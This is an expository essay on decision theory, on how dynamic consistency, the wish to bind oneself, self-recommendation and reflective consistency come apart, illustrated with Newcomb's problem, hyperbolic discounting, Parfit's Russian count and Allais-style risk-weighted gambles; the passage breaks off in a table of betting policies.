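# Dynamic consistency, reflective consistency and self-recommendation: how the properties come apart

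## The properties and how they are defined

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. Textbook problems mostly involve a single choice, but real agents choose repeatedly, foresee some of their later choices, and can often influence them. For example, a drinker hands the car keys to a friend, an owner appoints a manager, or a program rewrites its own code. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have asked whether an agent that follows a given theory will be "consistent" over time, or "stable" when it reflects on its own way of deciding. These words cover several properties, and an agent can have one without having the others.

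These properties all address the worry that each choice in a series can look sensible while the series as a whole serves the agent badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes someone who always plans to save for retirement but, whenever it is time to save, prefers one more small indulgence. Such a person may have a bad rule for choosing, or a good rule and shifting wants. To distinguish these cases, this report uses *decision procedure* to mean the rule by which an agent turns its beliefs and values into choices, not the beliefs and values themselves.

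### Expected utility and Newcomb's problem

A decision problem consists of some options, some states the world might be in, and a number (a utility) for how much the agent values each option's result in each state. Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, uses a medical example. A patient has one of two illnesses. Medicine 1 nearly cures Illness 1 (utility 9) and does nothing for Illness 2 (utility 3, the patient's present level). Medicine 2 makes Illness 1 worse (utility 0) and completely cures Illness 2 (utility 10). The patient is 40% confident of Illness 1 and 60% confident of Illness 2. The expected utility of a medicine is the average of its utilities, weighted by these probabilities:

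- Medicine 1: 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.4
- Medicine 2: 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6

So an expected utility maximizer takes Medicine 2.

Taking a pill has no bearing on which illness the patient already has, and the version of the theory due to the statistician Leonard Savage assumes this sort of independence everywhere. Without it, the theory needs a more general formula. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, writes it as

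EU(a) = Σ cr(w : a) × u(w)

where the sum runs over all the ways w the world might be, u(w) is the utility of w, and cr(w : a) is a placeholder for how probable w is on the supposition that the agent does a. Two theories fill the placeholder differently. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the ordinary conditional probability of w given a, so the act counts as evidence about everything correlated with it. Causal decision theory (CDT) uses the probability that w would come about if the agent did a, which leaves untouched whatever the act cannot influence.

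The two theories recommend the same choice in most problems but different choices in Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version in Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), a being with a superb record of prediction, the Predictor, sets out two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque. The agent may take only box B ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). If the Predictor expected the agent to one-box, it put $1,000,000 in box B; if it expected the agent to two-box, it left box B empty. The Predictor has already gone when the agent chooses.

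Suppose the Predictor is right 90% of the time about both EDT and CDT agents. For an EDT agent, one-boxing is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000. EDT agents therefore one-box, as they would if the Predictor were right any more than 50.05% of the time. A CDT agent reasons that nobody can now change what is in box B. If q is the probability that box B is full, one-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever q is, so CDT agents two-box.

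Nobody disputes that one-boxers tend to leave richer. Defenders of CDT reply, following Gibbard and Harper, that the Predictor has chosen to reward predicted irrationality. The cases below depend on what a CDT or EDT agent that foresaw the problem would want its own later choice to be, so this decades-old dispute can be left open here.

### Trees, plans and three kinds of chooser

A decision tree represents a sequence of choices. Its branches lead from one choice point to the next, sometimes through a chance event or a piece of news, and end in outcomes. A plan specifies one option for every choice point the agent might reach.

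Siniscalchi (2010) gives a small decision tree in *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity*. An urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are amber, and the other sixty are blue or green in a proportion the agent does not know. Someone will draw one ball. Before the draw, the agent chooses either a safe action or a contingent bet. The safe action pays 1/2 if the ball is amber or blue and 1 if it is green. The contingent bet also pays 1 if the ball is green. If the ball is not green, the agent learns this and must then bet on amber or blue for a prize of 1. The agent dislikes unknown proportions, and so values any bet at its lowest expected payoff across the possible compositions of the urn.

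| Plan | Pays on amber | Pays on blue | Pays on green | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Contingent bet, then amber | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Contingent bet, then blue | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |

The third plan looks best because it wins on sixty of the ninety balls, whatever the split between blue and green. Once the agent hears "not green", that guarantee no longer holds. There might be no blue balls, so a bet on blue is now worth 0, while a bet on amber is worth at least 1/3. The agent switches to amber, even though its tastes have not changed and it knew in advance that it might hear this news.

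Three kinds of agent handle this differently. A *naive* chooser ignores its later changes of mind. It takes the contingent bet intending to bet on blue, then bets on amber, and so carries out the plan it rated lowest of the three. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts that the contingent bet would lead it to bet on amber, worth 1/3, so it takes the safe action, worth 1/2. The economist Robert Strotz, quoted by Siniscalchi, described this rule in 1955 as choosing "the best plan among those that [s]he will actually follow". The label "sophisticated" goes back to the economist Peter Hammond in the 1970s. A *resolute* chooser, the kind Edward McClennen defended, takes the contingent bet and then bets on blue as planned, which is worth 2/3.

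Resolute choice gives the best result as judged by the agent's preferences at the first moment, but it is the hardest of the three approaches to make sense of, because the agent must bet on blue while preferring, all things considered, to bet on amber. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* argues that if the agent cares about keeping to its plans, that concern belongs in its valuation of the outcomes, and if it is not free to switch, the second choice point was not really a choice point. The entry therefore treats sophisticated choice as the rational approach. It also notes that the two approaches do not differ in the most famous case, that of Ulysses and the sirens, because the song changes what Ulysses wants. McClennen was concerned with agents like the one at the urn, whose values do not change.

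An *updateless* chooser would also bet on blue, but for a different reason. It picks the response that is best according to the beliefs it held before the observation, so it evaluates the bet on blue as a policy for the whole urn, including the green balls. Unlike a resolute chooser, it need not feel bound by an earlier plan or even remember making one.

### Five questions an agent can ask

The properties differ in who asks, when, and what the alternatives are.

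| Property | Question | Who asks, and when | Options compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic consistency | Does the plan survive? | The agent, at each later point on the plan's path | The rest of the plan, and the other acts open at that point |
| Wish to bind | Would I pay now to fix my later choice? | The agent, before the later choice | Leaving the choice open, or fixing it at a price |
| Self-recommendation | Would I pick this theory? | A user of the theory, facing a stated range of problems | Whole theories, judged by the choices they lead to |
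| Reflective consistency | Do I ever wish I decided differently? | The agent, with any problem in view | Its own procedure and all others, with every effect of having them |
| Reflective stability | Would I build only agents like this? | An agent about to rewrite itself or make a successor | Possible successors |

### Dynamic consistency

An agent is dynamically consistent if a plan that is choosable at the start is still choosable at every later point the agent reaches by following it. Siniscalchi's stronger version requires that whatever is optimal at a later point is also optimal from any earlier point, and that whatever is optimal from the earlier point is still optimal at the later one if the later point had a positive probability of being reached.

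Expected utility maximizers who update their probabilities in the standard way satisfy even the two-way version, as the urn example illustrates. If the agent assigns definite probabilities a, b and g to amber, blue and green, then at the start the contingent bet followed by amber is worth a + g, and the contingent bet followed by blue is worth b + g. Both include g, so amber is better exactly when a is greater than b. After "not green", the bets are worth a/(a + b) and b/(a + b), so their order is the same. The green term doesn't cancel for the cautious agent, because the worst possible make-up of the urn is different for each bet. Hammond turned this observation into an argument for expected utility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that only an agent that maximizes expected utility and updates by the standard rule can plan on any path that looks optimal at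 the first choice point. McClennen and the economist Mark Machina rejected his argument because it assumes sophisticated choice.

Economists use "dynamic consistency" for both a property of preferences and a property of plans. Preferences are dynamically consistent if the agent ranks two prospects the same way whether the relevant uncertainty resolves before or after it chooses. A plan is dynamically consistent if the agent adopts it at the start, still endorses it at every later re-evaluation, and carries it out. The two properties coincide under expected utility, but otherwise they can differ. The sophisticated chooser at the urn lacks the first property because it ranks blue over amber before the news and amber over blue after it. It still has the second, because it plans to take the safe action and then takes it.

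A definition in terms of "choosable" plans must therefore specify which plans the agent compares. In the cases that follow, the agent compares all the plans in the tree as courses of action, including those it expects to abandon. Sophistication limits the harm from conflict between earlier and later choices, but the sophisticated chooser is still dynamically inconsistent by this test, because the contingent bet followed by blue was choosable at the start and is not choosable later.

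### The wish to bind

An agent has a wish to bind if it would pay now to fix its own later choice. The sophisticated chooser at the urn has a plan worth 2/3 if its second bet is fixed on blue, but otherwise it settles for 1/2. It would therefore pay any amount less than the difference, 1/6, to fix that bet.

Meacham distinguishes two things that "binding" might mean. It might be an extra option, such as a button that delivers the outcome of a whole course of action without further choices, or it might be willpower, the capacity to form a plan and invariably carry it out. When an agent that always acts as its theory directs wishes to bind itself, it is wishing for the extra option, because willpower would not help it. If its plan conforms to the theory, the agent would have done the same anyway, and if the plan does not conform, an agent that carried it out would no longer be following the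 theory.

An agent's wish to bind itself is not a reliable sign of dynamic inconsistency. A naive chooser is dynamically inconsistent but has no such wish, because it does not foresee that it will change its mind. Fixing a choice early can also have effects that making the same choice later would not, for instance on someone trying to predict it, and an agent might give something up for those effects without expecting to change its mind.

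Philosophers also disagree about whether the wish reflects badly on a theory. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne argued in 2004 that rational agents do badly in certain situations merely because they cannot bind themselves, and that this inability is not a defect in their reasoning. Meacham draws a general principle from this, that a bad result does not count against a theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves, and argues that the principle should be rejected.

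### Self-recommendation

The philosopher Brian Skyrms observed in 1982 that choosing a decision theory is itself a decision problem, to which a decision theory can be applied. A theory is *self-recommending* for a given range of problems if, when an agent uses it to choose among theories for those problems, it is one of the permissible choices. Otherwise it is *self-undermining*. Pettigrew argues that no self-undermining theory can be correct, because a theory that gives exactly the true verdicts about what is permissible could hardly be impermissible to use, at least for an agent able to work out those verdicts. Being self-recommending does little to show that a theory is correct, since a theory that permits everything is self-recommending.

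An example from Pettigrew (2025), in *Choosing from a point of view*, shows how the test works. Verity is one-third confident that the tennis player Jasmine Paolini will win a match. Someone will offer her a bet that pays £10 if Paolini wins. She does not yet know the price, and every price from £0 to £10 is equally likely. As an expected utility maximizer, she would buy at any price below £3.33. If the rule is instead to buy at any price up to £k, she expects a profit of (10k/3 − k²/2)/10 pounds. This is highest, at about 56p, when k is 3.33, her own threshold. A delegate who was 50% confident in Paolini would buy at prices up to £5, and Verity would expect only about 42p from that. She would therefore hand the decision only to someone who chooses as she does.

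*Choosing How to Choose* (Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek, 2025) shows that Savage-style expected utility theory always endorses its own ways of picking. But the theory does not cover problems in which the probability of a state depends on the act, such as Newcomb's problem. Pettigrew lists as an open worry that every theory for such problems may be self-undermining.

Whether CDT recommends itself can depend on the range of problems, even without a Predictor. Meacham uses a puzzle from Arntzenius and colleagues in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces (a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on) and offers them all to Eve within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, but if she accepts infinitely many, God expels her from Eden, which is worth −10 to her. Taking any given piece leaves her better off whatever she does about the others, so if she follows CDT, she takes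 every piece and ends with 1 − 10 = −9. A rule that takes the first hundred pieces and stops would leave her with almost 1, so if she used CDT to choose a rule, she would not choose CDT.

Meacham sets aside three kinds of agent for whom failing the test would mean little: those who expect to forget or to update badly, those who expect their values to change, and those who expect to fail to follow the theory. For example, an agent who knows how a coin landed but will forget before she can bet on it would rather be someone who always bets on the right side, because she expects her memory to fail.

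A theory may permit several options. Pettigrew calls such a theory *strongly* self-undermining if every way of picking among them is impermissible by its own standard, and *weakly* self-undermining if only some ways are. In this report, "self-undermining" alone means the strong kind.

### Reflective consistency

Yudkowsky calls a decision algorithm reflectively consistent if an agent using it never wishes she had a different one, and reflectively inconsistent otherwise. The wish counts even if the agent can't change her algorithm. Examples of reflective inconsistency include a program that would rewrite its own code and a two-boxer who thinks about Newcomb's problem in advance and regrets not being a one-boxer.

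This resembles self-recommendation, and for a single ordinary problem the two may give the same answer. But Verity compared rules only by the bets they would lead her to make, while an agent asking Yudkowsky's question counts everything that follows from having a procedure, including how others treat those who have it. Never wishing for another procedure is also a demanding standard, because someone can always invent a problem that rewards people for the procedure itself. Yudkowsky's example, the Alphabetical Box, rewards choosing in alphabetical order. He therefore counts such a wish against an agent only in *fair* problems, where the payoffs depend on what the agent does or would do and not on the procedure that produced the choice. He considers Newcomb's problem fair because the Predictor responds only to which boxes the agent will take. In 2010 he knew of no formal framework for comparing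 whole algorithms by expected utility, so he argued from one concrete problem at a time.

Others use "reflective consistency" differently. Some AI alignment researchers call a system reflectively consistent if it can approve the construction of similar systems. This is a weak requirement because the system may also approve very different ones. An agent that settles for any good-enough result, for example, might accept a successor like itself or one that always seeks the best. *Reflective Inconsistency*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, uses the term for disagreement between an earlier and a later self about what the earlier self should have done, given only what it knew at the time. Suppose someone pays $5 on Tuesday for an even chance of $6, and on Wednesday judges that the bet was never worth it. This counts as reflective inconsistency whether or not the bet won. LessWrong's companion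 entry, *Dynamic inconsistency*, covers disagreement about what the later self should do, as when someone resolves to leave the whisky until the weekend but later wants it sooner. Neither kind of disagreement requires a wish for a new algorithm. In the cases ahead, "reflective consistency" always has Yudkowsky's sense.

### Reflective stability and tiling

A property is reflectively stable if agents that have it approve only successors that also have it. Goals are the standard example. In Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he foresees the killings and objects to them now. By the same reasoning, an AI that wants only paperclips will want its successor to want paperclips. Opposite goals can each be stable, so a goal's stability doesn't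 show that it is good. The entry extends the point to decision theories, where an updateless procedure and the different procedure a CDT agent would write for its successor both seem able to persist.

*Tiling* is slightly weaker than reflective stability. A property tiles if an agent that has it is not motivated to remove it from its later selves or successors. Such an agent might be indifferent to a successor without the property, whereas an agent with a reflectively stable property would not approve of one. The term is used in a body of theorems about agents that must trust copies of themselves.

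### Whether one inconsistency brings another

Yudkowsky claims that every dynamically inconsistent agent is also reflectively inconsistent, because it wishes that its future algorithm would make a different decision. He denies the converse, because the Alphabetical Box can make an agent want its algorithm rewritten without disrupting any of its plans.

The cases will test this claim, which might fail in two ways. First, it assumes that the agent foresees its later choice. The naive chooser at the urn expects to bet on blue, so at the start it expects no choice that it would want to change. Second, the claim assumes that an agent that dislikes a future choice will want a different algorithm, when the agent might instead attribute that choice to its future beliefs or values. Meacham's restrictions on the test of self-recommendation exclude such agents, but Yudkowsky's claim, as he states it,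 includes them.

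## Preferences that change with time: wanting to bind oneself without faulting one's procedure

Yudkowsky's claim that dynamic inconsistency always brings reflective inconsistency is hardest to assess when an agent expects its preferences to change. For example, many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but thirty days later they would rather have $100 now than $110 tomorrow. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) point out that a rational agent could behave this way because of how it discounts, meaning how much less weight it gives a reward the later it comes.

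### A reversal the agent can foresee

A hyperbolic discounter values a reward of size A that is D days away at A/(1 + D). Suppose that on day 10 such an agent must choose between 60 units that day and 100 units on day 11.

| Day of evaluation | Value of 60 on day 10 | Value of 100 on day 11 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60/11 = 5.45 | 100/12 = 8.33 | 100 |
| 9 | 60/2 = 30 | 100/3 = 33.33 | 100 |
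| 10 | 60 | 100/2 = 50 | 60 |

The agent would choose to wait for the 100 on any day from day 0 to day 9, but not on day 10, so it is dynamically inconsistent. If it foresees this, it knows on day 0 that it will end up with the 60 unless it binds itself. It would therefore give up as much as 8.33 − 5.45 = 2.88 units that day to fix its choice. If it could give up part of the later reward instead, it would sacrifice as much as 34.55 of the 100, because 65.45 units on day 11 are worth the same to it on day 0 as 60 units on day 10. On day 10 it would give up as much as 10 units to undo the arrangement.

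Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, traced reversals of this kind to discounting by distance from the present. Someone might look forward to champagne on September 26 because it is a birthday, and that reason is equally strong however near the date is. But if they care more about the date merely because it is close, its weight grows as the day approaches. Strotz showed that an agent who discounts by distance keeps to its plans in general only if it discounts exponentially, so that each further day of delay reduces a reward's weight by the same proportion. Such an agent can still be impatient. If it halved a reward's weight for every day of delay, it would take the 60 over the 100, as it had always planned to.

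Strotz thought that people often pay to bind themselves. He took his own salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, giving up interest he could have earned. Agents who don't foresee that their preferences will change can do far worse. Lattimore and Hutter describe one that cares only about the present step and the next. It can stop now for a reward of 1/2, at the next step for 2/3, and later for still more. At every step it plans to stop at the following one, so it never stops and gets no reward.

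### What the discounter would turn itself into

Suppose the agent can rewrite itself on day 0. It wants its later choices to be the best ones as judged on day 0, so it would permanently fix each calendar date's weight at its day-0 value. Day 10 keeps the weight 1/11 and day 11 keeps 1/12. On day 10, the rewritten agent compares 60/11 with 100/12 and waits for the 100.

This method works for any discounter. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent is time-consistent exactly when, on every later day, its weights for the remaining dates are a constant multiple of its original weights. Multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change which plan has the highest total. But if the ratio between two dates' weights changes, there is a pair of rewards, one on each date, that the agent ranks one way before the change and the other way after it. Frozen weights always satisfy the condition,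 while weights that the agent recalculates from the present each day satisfy it only if they are exponential.

How much the successor discounts a delayed reward depends on the date. On day s, it gives a reward D days away (1 + s)/(1 + s + D) times the weight of an immediate reward.

| Agent | Weight of a reward 1 day away | Weight of a reward 30 days away |
|---|---|---|
| Original, on any day | 0.50 | 0.03 |
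| Successor, day 0 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Successor, day 10 | 0.92 | 0.27 |
| Successor, day 100 | 0.99 | 0.77 |

So after day 0, the successor's discount curve, measured from its own present, is still a hyperbola, but it gets flatter each day. It therefore matches neither the original formula nor an exponential one. The LessWrong post *a hypothesis concerning discounting* makes the same prediction about a hyperbolic discounter that could modify itself perfectly.

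*Time Consistency* (Halevy 2015) defines three properties of preferences. Preferences are *stationary* if the ranking of two rewards on a given day depends only on their sizes and the delay between them, not on how far off they both are. They are *time invariant* if the agent ranks rewards the same way every day, with delays measured from that day. They are *time consistent* if the ranking of two dated rewards stays the same as the days pass. Any two of these properties imply the third. An exponential discounter with a constant rate has all three. The hyperbolic discounter has only time invariance, which it gives up when it rewrites itself into a successor that has only time consistency.

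Some people's choices resemble the successor's. Halevy had university students choose between a payment at once and a payment a week later, and between the same two payments, both delayed by some weeks. When those weeks had passed, the students chose again. More than half were time consistent, but about a quarter of these did not have stationary preferences. About half of the time-inconsistent students did have stationary preferences, so a bias toward immediate payment could not explain their reversals. A reversal alone therefore does not show that someone has this bias, and Halevy suggests that an unforeseen need for cash might explain some of these reversals.

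### The Russian who expects his ideals to fade

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a person who expects a more familiar kind of change. In the version in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018), Pyotr is a nineteenth-century Russian count and fervent socialist who will inherit vast estates when his father dies. He wants to give them to the peasants who farm them, but he has seen many young socialists turn bourgeois and fears that he will too. He therefore signs a document that will transfer the land automatically and that only his wife Anna can void. He has her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to void it, and years later he does ask.

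Parfit asked whether the older man can release Anna from her promise. He thought not, because in an ethically important sense the older Pyotr is no longer the person to whom she made it. But for a decision procedure, the younger man's reasoning is what matters. Suppose the young Pyotr values giving the land away at 10 and keeping it at 0, and is 90% sure that he will lose his ideals and reverse these values. Without the document, he expects 0.1 × 10 = 1. With it he gets 10, so he would give up as much as 9 in value to have it.

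Pyotr is dynamically inconsistent, since he can choose the plan to give the land away now but does not expect to find it choosable later. Yet he sees no fault in how his older self will decide. Expected utility maximization leads a socialist heir to give the land away and a bourgeois heir to keep it, and Pyotr objects only to the bourgeois values. If he could build a successor to manage the estate, it would maximize expected utility too, with his present values. (An owner sometimes does better by appointing someone with different goals, but nothing in Pyotr's situation favors that.)

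If Pyotr could do nothing to protect his ideals except change his rule, however, he would prefer a different procedure. He would welcome the rule "maximize expected utility by the values you held at twenty-five", which would bind his older self as firmly as the document does, but only because he expects his values to change. Meacham's test of self-recommendation leaves out agents who expect such a change. Pyotr is a counterexample to the claim that dynamic inconsistency always brings reflective inconsistency only if Yudkowsky's test does the same, by asking whether an agent would still want another procedure if its values stayed fixed.

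### Whether discounting is a value or part of the procedure

Like Pyotr, the hyperbolic discounter wants to bind a later self that will want something else. Whether the discounter also wants a different procedure depends on how we classify its discounting.

If discounting is a value, then on day 0 the agent cares about days 10 and 11 in the ratio 12 to 11, and on day 10 in the ratio 2 to 1. Its procedure is to weight each reward by how much it now cares about the date and choose the option with the largest total. The successor uses the same procedure, but its weights no longer change. On this view, the discounter is in Pyotr's position, with values that change every day.

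If discounting is part of the procedure, the agent values a unit of reward equally whenever it arrives, and its rule for choosing includes the step "divide by one plus the delay from now". Its values never change, but on day 0 it wants its day-10 self to divide by something else. It is therefore reflectively inconsistent, as Yudkowsky's claim predicts.

The agent follows the same instruction every day, which favors the procedural reading. Schwarz observes in *Time consistency and stationarity* that an agent can come to disagree with its earlier self even though its basic preferences, stated relative to the present, do not change. An agent that always prefers 60 now to 100 tomorrow can truthfully say that it has not changed its mind. Schwarz is also not entirely convinced that such disagreement is irrational.

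However, the agent's choice of successor counts against this reading. The successor keeps the day-0 weights and removes only the daily recalculation. If the agent valued all dates equally and only its rule prevented it from acting on that, it would remove the discounting too. Its successor would then give up 60 units on day 0 for 61 on day 1,000. The agent would refuse to build such a successor, because on day 0 it values those 61 units at 61/1,001, or about 0.06. The weights therefore behave like values and the recalculation like part of the procedure, which is why neither classification fits perfectly.

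If we treat the weights as values, any agent that abandons a plan could say that its values had changed. Strotz offers a way to check. He contrasts two people who have both learned to save steadily. One has come to discount exponentially and never wants to bind a later self. The other still has the old weights but has learned to act consistently despite them. This second person would still bind a later self when circumstances allowed it, and occasionally splurges or binges. So an agent's willingness to bind itself is evidence about its weights, whether or not it has learned to keep to a plan. A naive agent and a sophisticated one can likewise have identical weights, and *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) notes that there are several ways to formalize what it means for an agent to "use" hyperbolic discounting.

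Parfit also argued that people may reasonably care less about a later self that shares fewer of their memories, beliefs and character traits. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, whose argument Pettigrew discusses, pointed out that many of these connections fade within an hour while others last for years. Concern based on them would therefore fall steeply at first and then level off, as it does for a hyperbolic discounter.

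Ahmed took this as an objection to Parfit, because someone who discounts like this is open to exploitation. Suppose the discounter starts with a claim to the 60. A trader could charge it 2 units on day 0 to exchange that for the 100, and 9 units on day 10 to change back. The discounter would then have the same claim it started with, but would have lost 11 units. (A sophisticated agent would refuse the first trade unless it was irrevocable.) Pettigrew grants that the discounter is exploitable but denies that this makes it irrational, since the same kind of trade works on anyone whose preferences change for any reason. A lawyer could charge the young Pyotr for the document and the older Pyotr for annulling it. If exploitability showed that the discounter's procedure was faulty, it would show the same about Pyotr's.

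### Choosing for all of one's selves

Pyotr and the discounter each act on the values they have when they choose. Pettigrew proposes that a person should instead act on a weighted average of the utilities of their past, present and future selves, combined with their present beliefs about what is likely. In one of his examples, Fernando's pension scheme offers him an irrevocable choice to donate 10% of his payments to effective charities after he retires. Fernando wants to accept now, but he knows that once he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children.

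Suppose the present Fernando values accepting at 8 and declining at 4, while the retired Fernando will value them at 2 and 10. If we average these values, with weight w on the retired self and 1 − w on the present self, accepting is worth 8 − 6w and declining is worth 4 + 6w. Fernando should bind himself if w is less than 1/3, but he should decline if the two selves have equal weight.

Pettigrew rejects a requirement of equal weights because it makes abandoning one's values too easy. It could require someone in an oppressive society to learn to like the oppression, even when that person could have reduced it. He suggests giving more weight to selves whose values are closer to one's present ones, and concludes that Fernando should accept.

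But weights that favor the present self change as time passes, much like the discounter's. If Fernando always gives 4/5 of the weight to his current self, accepting scores 6.8 today and declining scores 5.2, but at retirement declining scores 8.8 and accepting scores 3.2. So he still has a reason to bind himself, since doing so could gain him up to 1.6 by today's average. He could avoid the reversal by permanently giving the 4/5 to his younger self, as the discounter does when it freezes its weights. Millner (2018) makes a similar point about groups, whose collective choices can be time consistent without being time invariant.

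Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that the theory gives Fernando no practical guidance, since the only requirement of rationality it places on the weights is that they add up to one. Pettigrew's advice to favor similar selves is optional, and Burri doubts that it is good advice. She imagines Fernanda, who would now like to spend the money on quirky portraits but will prefer to give it to charity when she retires. By Pettigrew's reasoning, she should commit herself to the portraits. Burri thinks Fernanda could reasonably give more weight to her later values because they are morally better, a judgment that the theory allows but does not provide.

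The objection is sound, though Burri doubts that any decision theory could do much better. Fernando lacks a reason to favor one set of values over another, and he would still lack it if he replaced expected utility maximization with another way of turning values into choices.

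## Risk-averse choice: losing in a sequence and still recommending oneself

Pyotr and the hyperbolic discounter can both attribute the later choice they dislike to a change in what they will want. Other agents abandon their own plans even though their values stay the same and they update their beliefs in the standard way. They do so because they avoid risk in a way that violates expected utility theory.

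### Risk-weighted expected utility

An expected utility maximizer may turn down a gamble for money because a second thousand dollars is worth less to her than the first. But once she has assigned utilities to the outcomes, she must weight each one by its probability alone. Buchak argues in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* that a rational agent may also give extra weight to an option's worse outcomes. On this view, an agent's choices depend on her utilities, her probabilities, and how much extra weight she gives to worse outcomes.

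A risk function r represents the third attitude. It converts probabilities into weights, rising continuously from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. To value an option, list its possible utilities from worst to best as u₁, u₂, …, uₙ. Its risk-weighted expected utility (REU) is

REU = u₁ + r(p₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + … + r(pₙ) × (uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

where p₂ is the probability of getting at least u₂, and so on. The agent starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by the weight for the chance of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a coin toss for 3 or 0 is worth 0 + 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, so the agent would rather have 1 for certain, although the toss has an expected utility of 1.5.

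### The Allais gambles

Buchak's theory permits a pattern of preferences that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Yudkowsky gives a version with four gambles. The last column of the table below shows what each gamble is worth to an agent who values money linearly and has the risk function r(p) = (p + p³)/2.

| Gamble | Prize | Probability | REU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2,500 | 33/34 | 2,356.15 |
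| B | $2,400 | 1 | 2,400.00 |
| C | $2,500 | 33/100 | 457.42 |
| D | $2,400 | 34/100 | 455.16 |

Like many people, this agent prefers B to A but C to D. No expected utility maximizer can, because C is just a 34% chance of playing A, and D is a 34% chance of playing B. Multiplying both expected utilities by 0.34 cannot change their order. (Some risk-averse agents also avoid the reversal. If r is a power of p, such as p² or p³, then r(0.33)/r(0.34) equals r(33/34), and the agent ranks both pairs the same way.)

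Yudkowsky turns the gambles into a game. At noon someone rolls a hundred-sided die. If it shows more than 34, the game ends with no prize. Otherwise, a switch with settings X and Y determines the prize at 12:05. Y pays $2,400, and X pays $2,500 unless a 34-sided die shows 34. The switch starts at Y. Before noon, Y amounts to gamble D and X to gamble C, so the agent pays a penny to move the switch to X. If the game continues after the first roll, the choice is between A and B, and the agent pays another penny to move the switch back to Y. It has then spent two cents, and the switch is where it started. If the game ends at noon, the agent has still lost the first penny.

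A naive chooser plays this way. A sophisticated chooser foresees the second move, so it keeps its penny and settles for 455.16. It would pay up to $2.26 before noon to lock the switch at X. A resolute chooser moves the switch to X and leaves it there.

The agent is dynamically inconsistent, since it can choose the plan "set the switch to X" before noon but not at 12:05. It can't use Pyotr's excuse, because neither how it values money nor its risk function has changed, and it has learned only that the die came up 34 or lower. If it foresees the reversal, it wants its 12:05 self to choose differently given the same values and evidence, which means it wants that self to use a different procedure. So Yudkowsky's claim that dynamic inconsistency brings reflective inconsistency holds in this game for an agent that can see ahead.

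### Losing in one sequence and doing well elsewhere

Pettigrew thinks that an agent who can lose money in this way need not reject its own theory when choosing among theories. A sequence of bets designed to exploit a rule gives no information about how the rule performs in other situations, and a rule that does badly in one situation may do well enough in others to compensate.

Pettigrew's blog post *Self-recommending decision theories* (2022) illustrates this with *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. Suppose an agent who follows maximin can have 1 for certain or a gamble that gives 3 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. The agent takes the 1. Next the agent can have another 1 for certain or a gamble that gives 0 if it rains and 3 if it doesn't, and again takes the 1, for a total of 2. Taking both gambles would have given 3 whatever the weather.

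Yet maximin recommends itself for any range of single choices. An agent who uses maximin to choose among theories compares the lowest utility each theory could bring. Suppose a rival theory had a higher minimum than maximin. Then in the problem where maximin reaches its minimum, the rival would select an option whose utility is above that minimum in every state. That option would have a better worst outcome than the one maximin selects, which is impossible because maximin always selects an option with the best worst outcome.

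This result is a weak defence of maximin, which would take £1 for certain over a 99% chance of £10 trillion and a 1% chance of 99p. The proof also depends on treating each choice as a separate problem. If the agent knows that it will face both weather gambles and counts its total winnings, maximin guarantees 2 and gambling twice guarantees 3, so maximin does not recommend itself in that case.

### Two bets on Paolini

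Risk-weighted utility can be exploitable and still recommend itself, even when the range includes the sequence that causes the loss. In the lecture that introduced Verity, Pettigrew (2025) has a bookmaker offer bets on Paolini's match that cost £1 and pay £3 if they win. Each side is 50% likely to win, and the agent has the very risk-averse function r(p) = p³. A single bet gains £2 or loses £1, so it is worth −1 + (1/2)³ × 3 = −0.625, and the agent declines it.

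Now suppose the bookmaker offers a bet on Paolini to win and then a bet on her to lose. Accepting both guarantees a profit of 1, because one bet gains 2 and the other loses 1. An agent who judges each bet by itself declines both and gains nothing.

But the agent may not know what the second bet will be. Suppose it is equally likely to be a repeat of the first bet or an opposite bet, on Paolini to lose. There are four equally likely situations, and eight policies, since the agent must decide whether to take the first bet, an opposite second bet and a repeated second bet. Six of the policies appear below with their total winnings.

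| Policy | Opposite bets, Paolini wins | Opposite bets, Paolini loses | Repeated bet, Paolini wins | Repeated bet, Paolini loses | REU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accept the first bet, then only an opposite one | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | −0.14 |
| Accept only bets on a loss | −1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.55 |
| Accept only the first bet | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | −0.63 |
| Accept everything | 1 | 1 | 4 | −2 | −0.69 |
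| Accept only bets on a win | 2 | −1 | 4 | −2 | −1.17 |

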